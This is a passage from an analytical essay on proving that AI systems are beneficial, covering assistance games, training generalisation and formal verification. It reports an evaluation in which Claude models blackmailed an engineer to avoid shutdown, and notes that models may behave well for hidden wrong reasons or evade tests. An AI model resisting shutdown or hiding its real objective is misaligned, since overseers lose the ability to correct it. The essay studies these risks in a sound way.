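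Nobody knows how far this assistant falls short of the best possible policy, so a theorem about the best policy doesn't apply to it. The assistant could still be better than no assistant, and the experiment measured this directly, but only in one game, where the person has a complete plan and every mistake loses one point. Sixteen people are also too few to reveal a rare but serious harm.

### What training produces

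In the Minecraft experiment, the training program had access to the plan and could reward the assistant for serving the person's real goal. *AssistanceZero* suggests a similar method for a language model. One model would play a user with a written task that the assistant can't see, and a second would then read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it. The judge's score would stand in for the human's utility.

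Even with a perfect judge, the trained machine might not follow the intended rule. Training adjusts a network until it scores well in the training situations, and very different rules can score equally well there. A machine trained only in attics might have learned to do what its owner wants, or to ask before it moves old papers. These two rules would lead it to act differently when it finds a box of photographs in the cellar. Neth grants for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules such as maximising expected utility, but notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

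In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far good behaviour carries over to new situations in Claude, Anthropic's language model. They tested it on fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. An older version, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations cut this to 15%. When the examples also showed good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits.

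Training on a different set of examples, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked as well on the test with about 1/28 as much data. It also gave the best results on a broader assessment. So training can carry over to new situations, but a good test score wasn't enough to tell whether it had.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found broad effects when they rewarded models at OpenAI for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one small open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models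 and that newer models had less room to improve.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

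*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies the internal processes of Anthropic's models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read a model's written reasoning may not notice when the model is behaving well for the wrong reason.

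None of these experiments trained a model on the payoff of an assistance game, so they are only indirect evidence about Russell's proposal. But they show that a company can't assume a model has adopted the objective it was trained on.

How much this matters depends on the harm the system can do. Suppose the trained attic machine follows the policy of asking, which is worth 7.6 on average, but with probability q does the worst thing it can instead. If the worst is throwing away the papers of exactly those owners who treasure them, that averages −5, and people still benefit on average as long as q is below 60%. If the worst is damage worth −5,000, q has to be below 0.15%. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about 2,000 independent trials without a failure, in situations like those the machine will meet. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like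 those in the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

### Proofs about finished systems

Some researchers want proofs about the finished system because testing can easily miss rare failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Russell, proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

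For the attic machine, the world model would contain the share of each type of owner, their error rate e and the value of each outcome. The specification might be that owners gain on average. Asking gives an average gain of 9 − 14e, so one line of algebra is enough to prove that the machine meets the specification whenever e is below 64%.

The proof can't show whether the numbers in the world model are right. The company that surveyed unrepresentative customers could have given a valid proof that its machine would benefit owners, even though the owners lost 2 on average.

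Andrew Dickson argues this point in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that the threats people worry about most involve physical and biological processes too complex to model in enough detail, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough either. If so, we could prove strong claims about software but not about its effects on the world. A cautious world model can allow for some of this ignorance by including many possibilities, but the more it includes, the more likely it is that one of them makes every useful action look unacceptable.

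Russell said in his 2024 talk that "safe is too general a property to define", because it depends on context and culture. He proposed that developers prove the narrower claim that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. To enforce this, he suggested proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running it. Hardware that ran only programs with a valid proof would not need an outside authority to certify them.

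Red lines are easier to specify than benefit, but staying behind them doesn't make a machine beneficial. A machine that did nothing would never cross one, and the attic machine could throw away every paper without crossing any of Russell's three red lines.

AI systems now prove hard theorems and write the proofs in a form that computers can check, so finding a proof is becoming less of an obstacle. A proof checker would have caught the formulas that Russell and his co-authors swapped in their paper on the off switch. But unless someone had written down the correct sign elsewhere, it would have missed the plus sign that a programmer typed by mistake in Carey's example, because the theorem would have been true of the faulty reward function.

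### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that anyone who wants to prove that AI is beneficial faces a dilemma over how much to assume. Interesting guarantees can be proved from strong assumptions, such as that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain to update correctly and has perfect access to people's preferences, but real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. Weak assumptions cover more machines but don't support much of a guarantee. Neth allows that some assumptions might be "just right", but he doubts that anyone can identify them while so little is known about future systems.

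One reply is that some theorems already assume very little about the machine. The learner that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use needs only a list of the actions it can take and the rewards it has received. It has no prior over preference types, doesn't need Bayesian updating, and isn't an expected-utility maximiser in Neth's sense. But the theorem makes strong assumptions about everything else. The human has to follow a demanding algorithm, the machine has to observe the reward, and the human's preferences can't change in response to what the machine does. The guarantee that Plaut and his co-authors prove also needs no prior, but it requires a suitable mentor.

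A better reply is that assumptions can be nearly true. Neth asks for a guarantee that the machine will always defer, which a small chance of error can destroy. A guarantee of average benefit can weaken gradually instead:

benefit ≥ G − Rδ − qD

Here G is the average benefit engineers have proved for their policy, assuming the prior is right. They can use any policy they have managed to compute, even if it isn't the best one. The prior is wrong about a share δ of owners, and R is the difference in benefit between the types of owner that gain most and least. As before, q is the probability that the finished machine departs from the policy. D is how far below G a departure could push the result.

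For the attic machine that asks, G is 7.6. Owners who want their papers gone average +9 and the others average −5, so R, the difference, is 14. Suppose the prior is wrong about 10% of owners (δ = 0.1), the machine departs from its policy 1% of the time (q = 0.01), and the worst outcome for an owner is −50. Owners still gain at least 7.6 − 1.4 − 0.6 = 5.6 on average. None of the assumptions is exactly true, but engineers can estimate δ from surveys and q from tests.

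Neth would object that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic, and that nobody has given good reasons to think such failures extremely unlikely. If the machine can do damage worth 5,000, departing from its policy 1% of the time causes an average loss of about 50, far more than the benefit. The reply therefore works best for machines that can't do much harm, and engineers can sometimes limit the harm a machine can do without proving anything about its values. If the attic machine can carry boxes only as far as the garage, the owner can still get her papers back, whatever the machine has learned.
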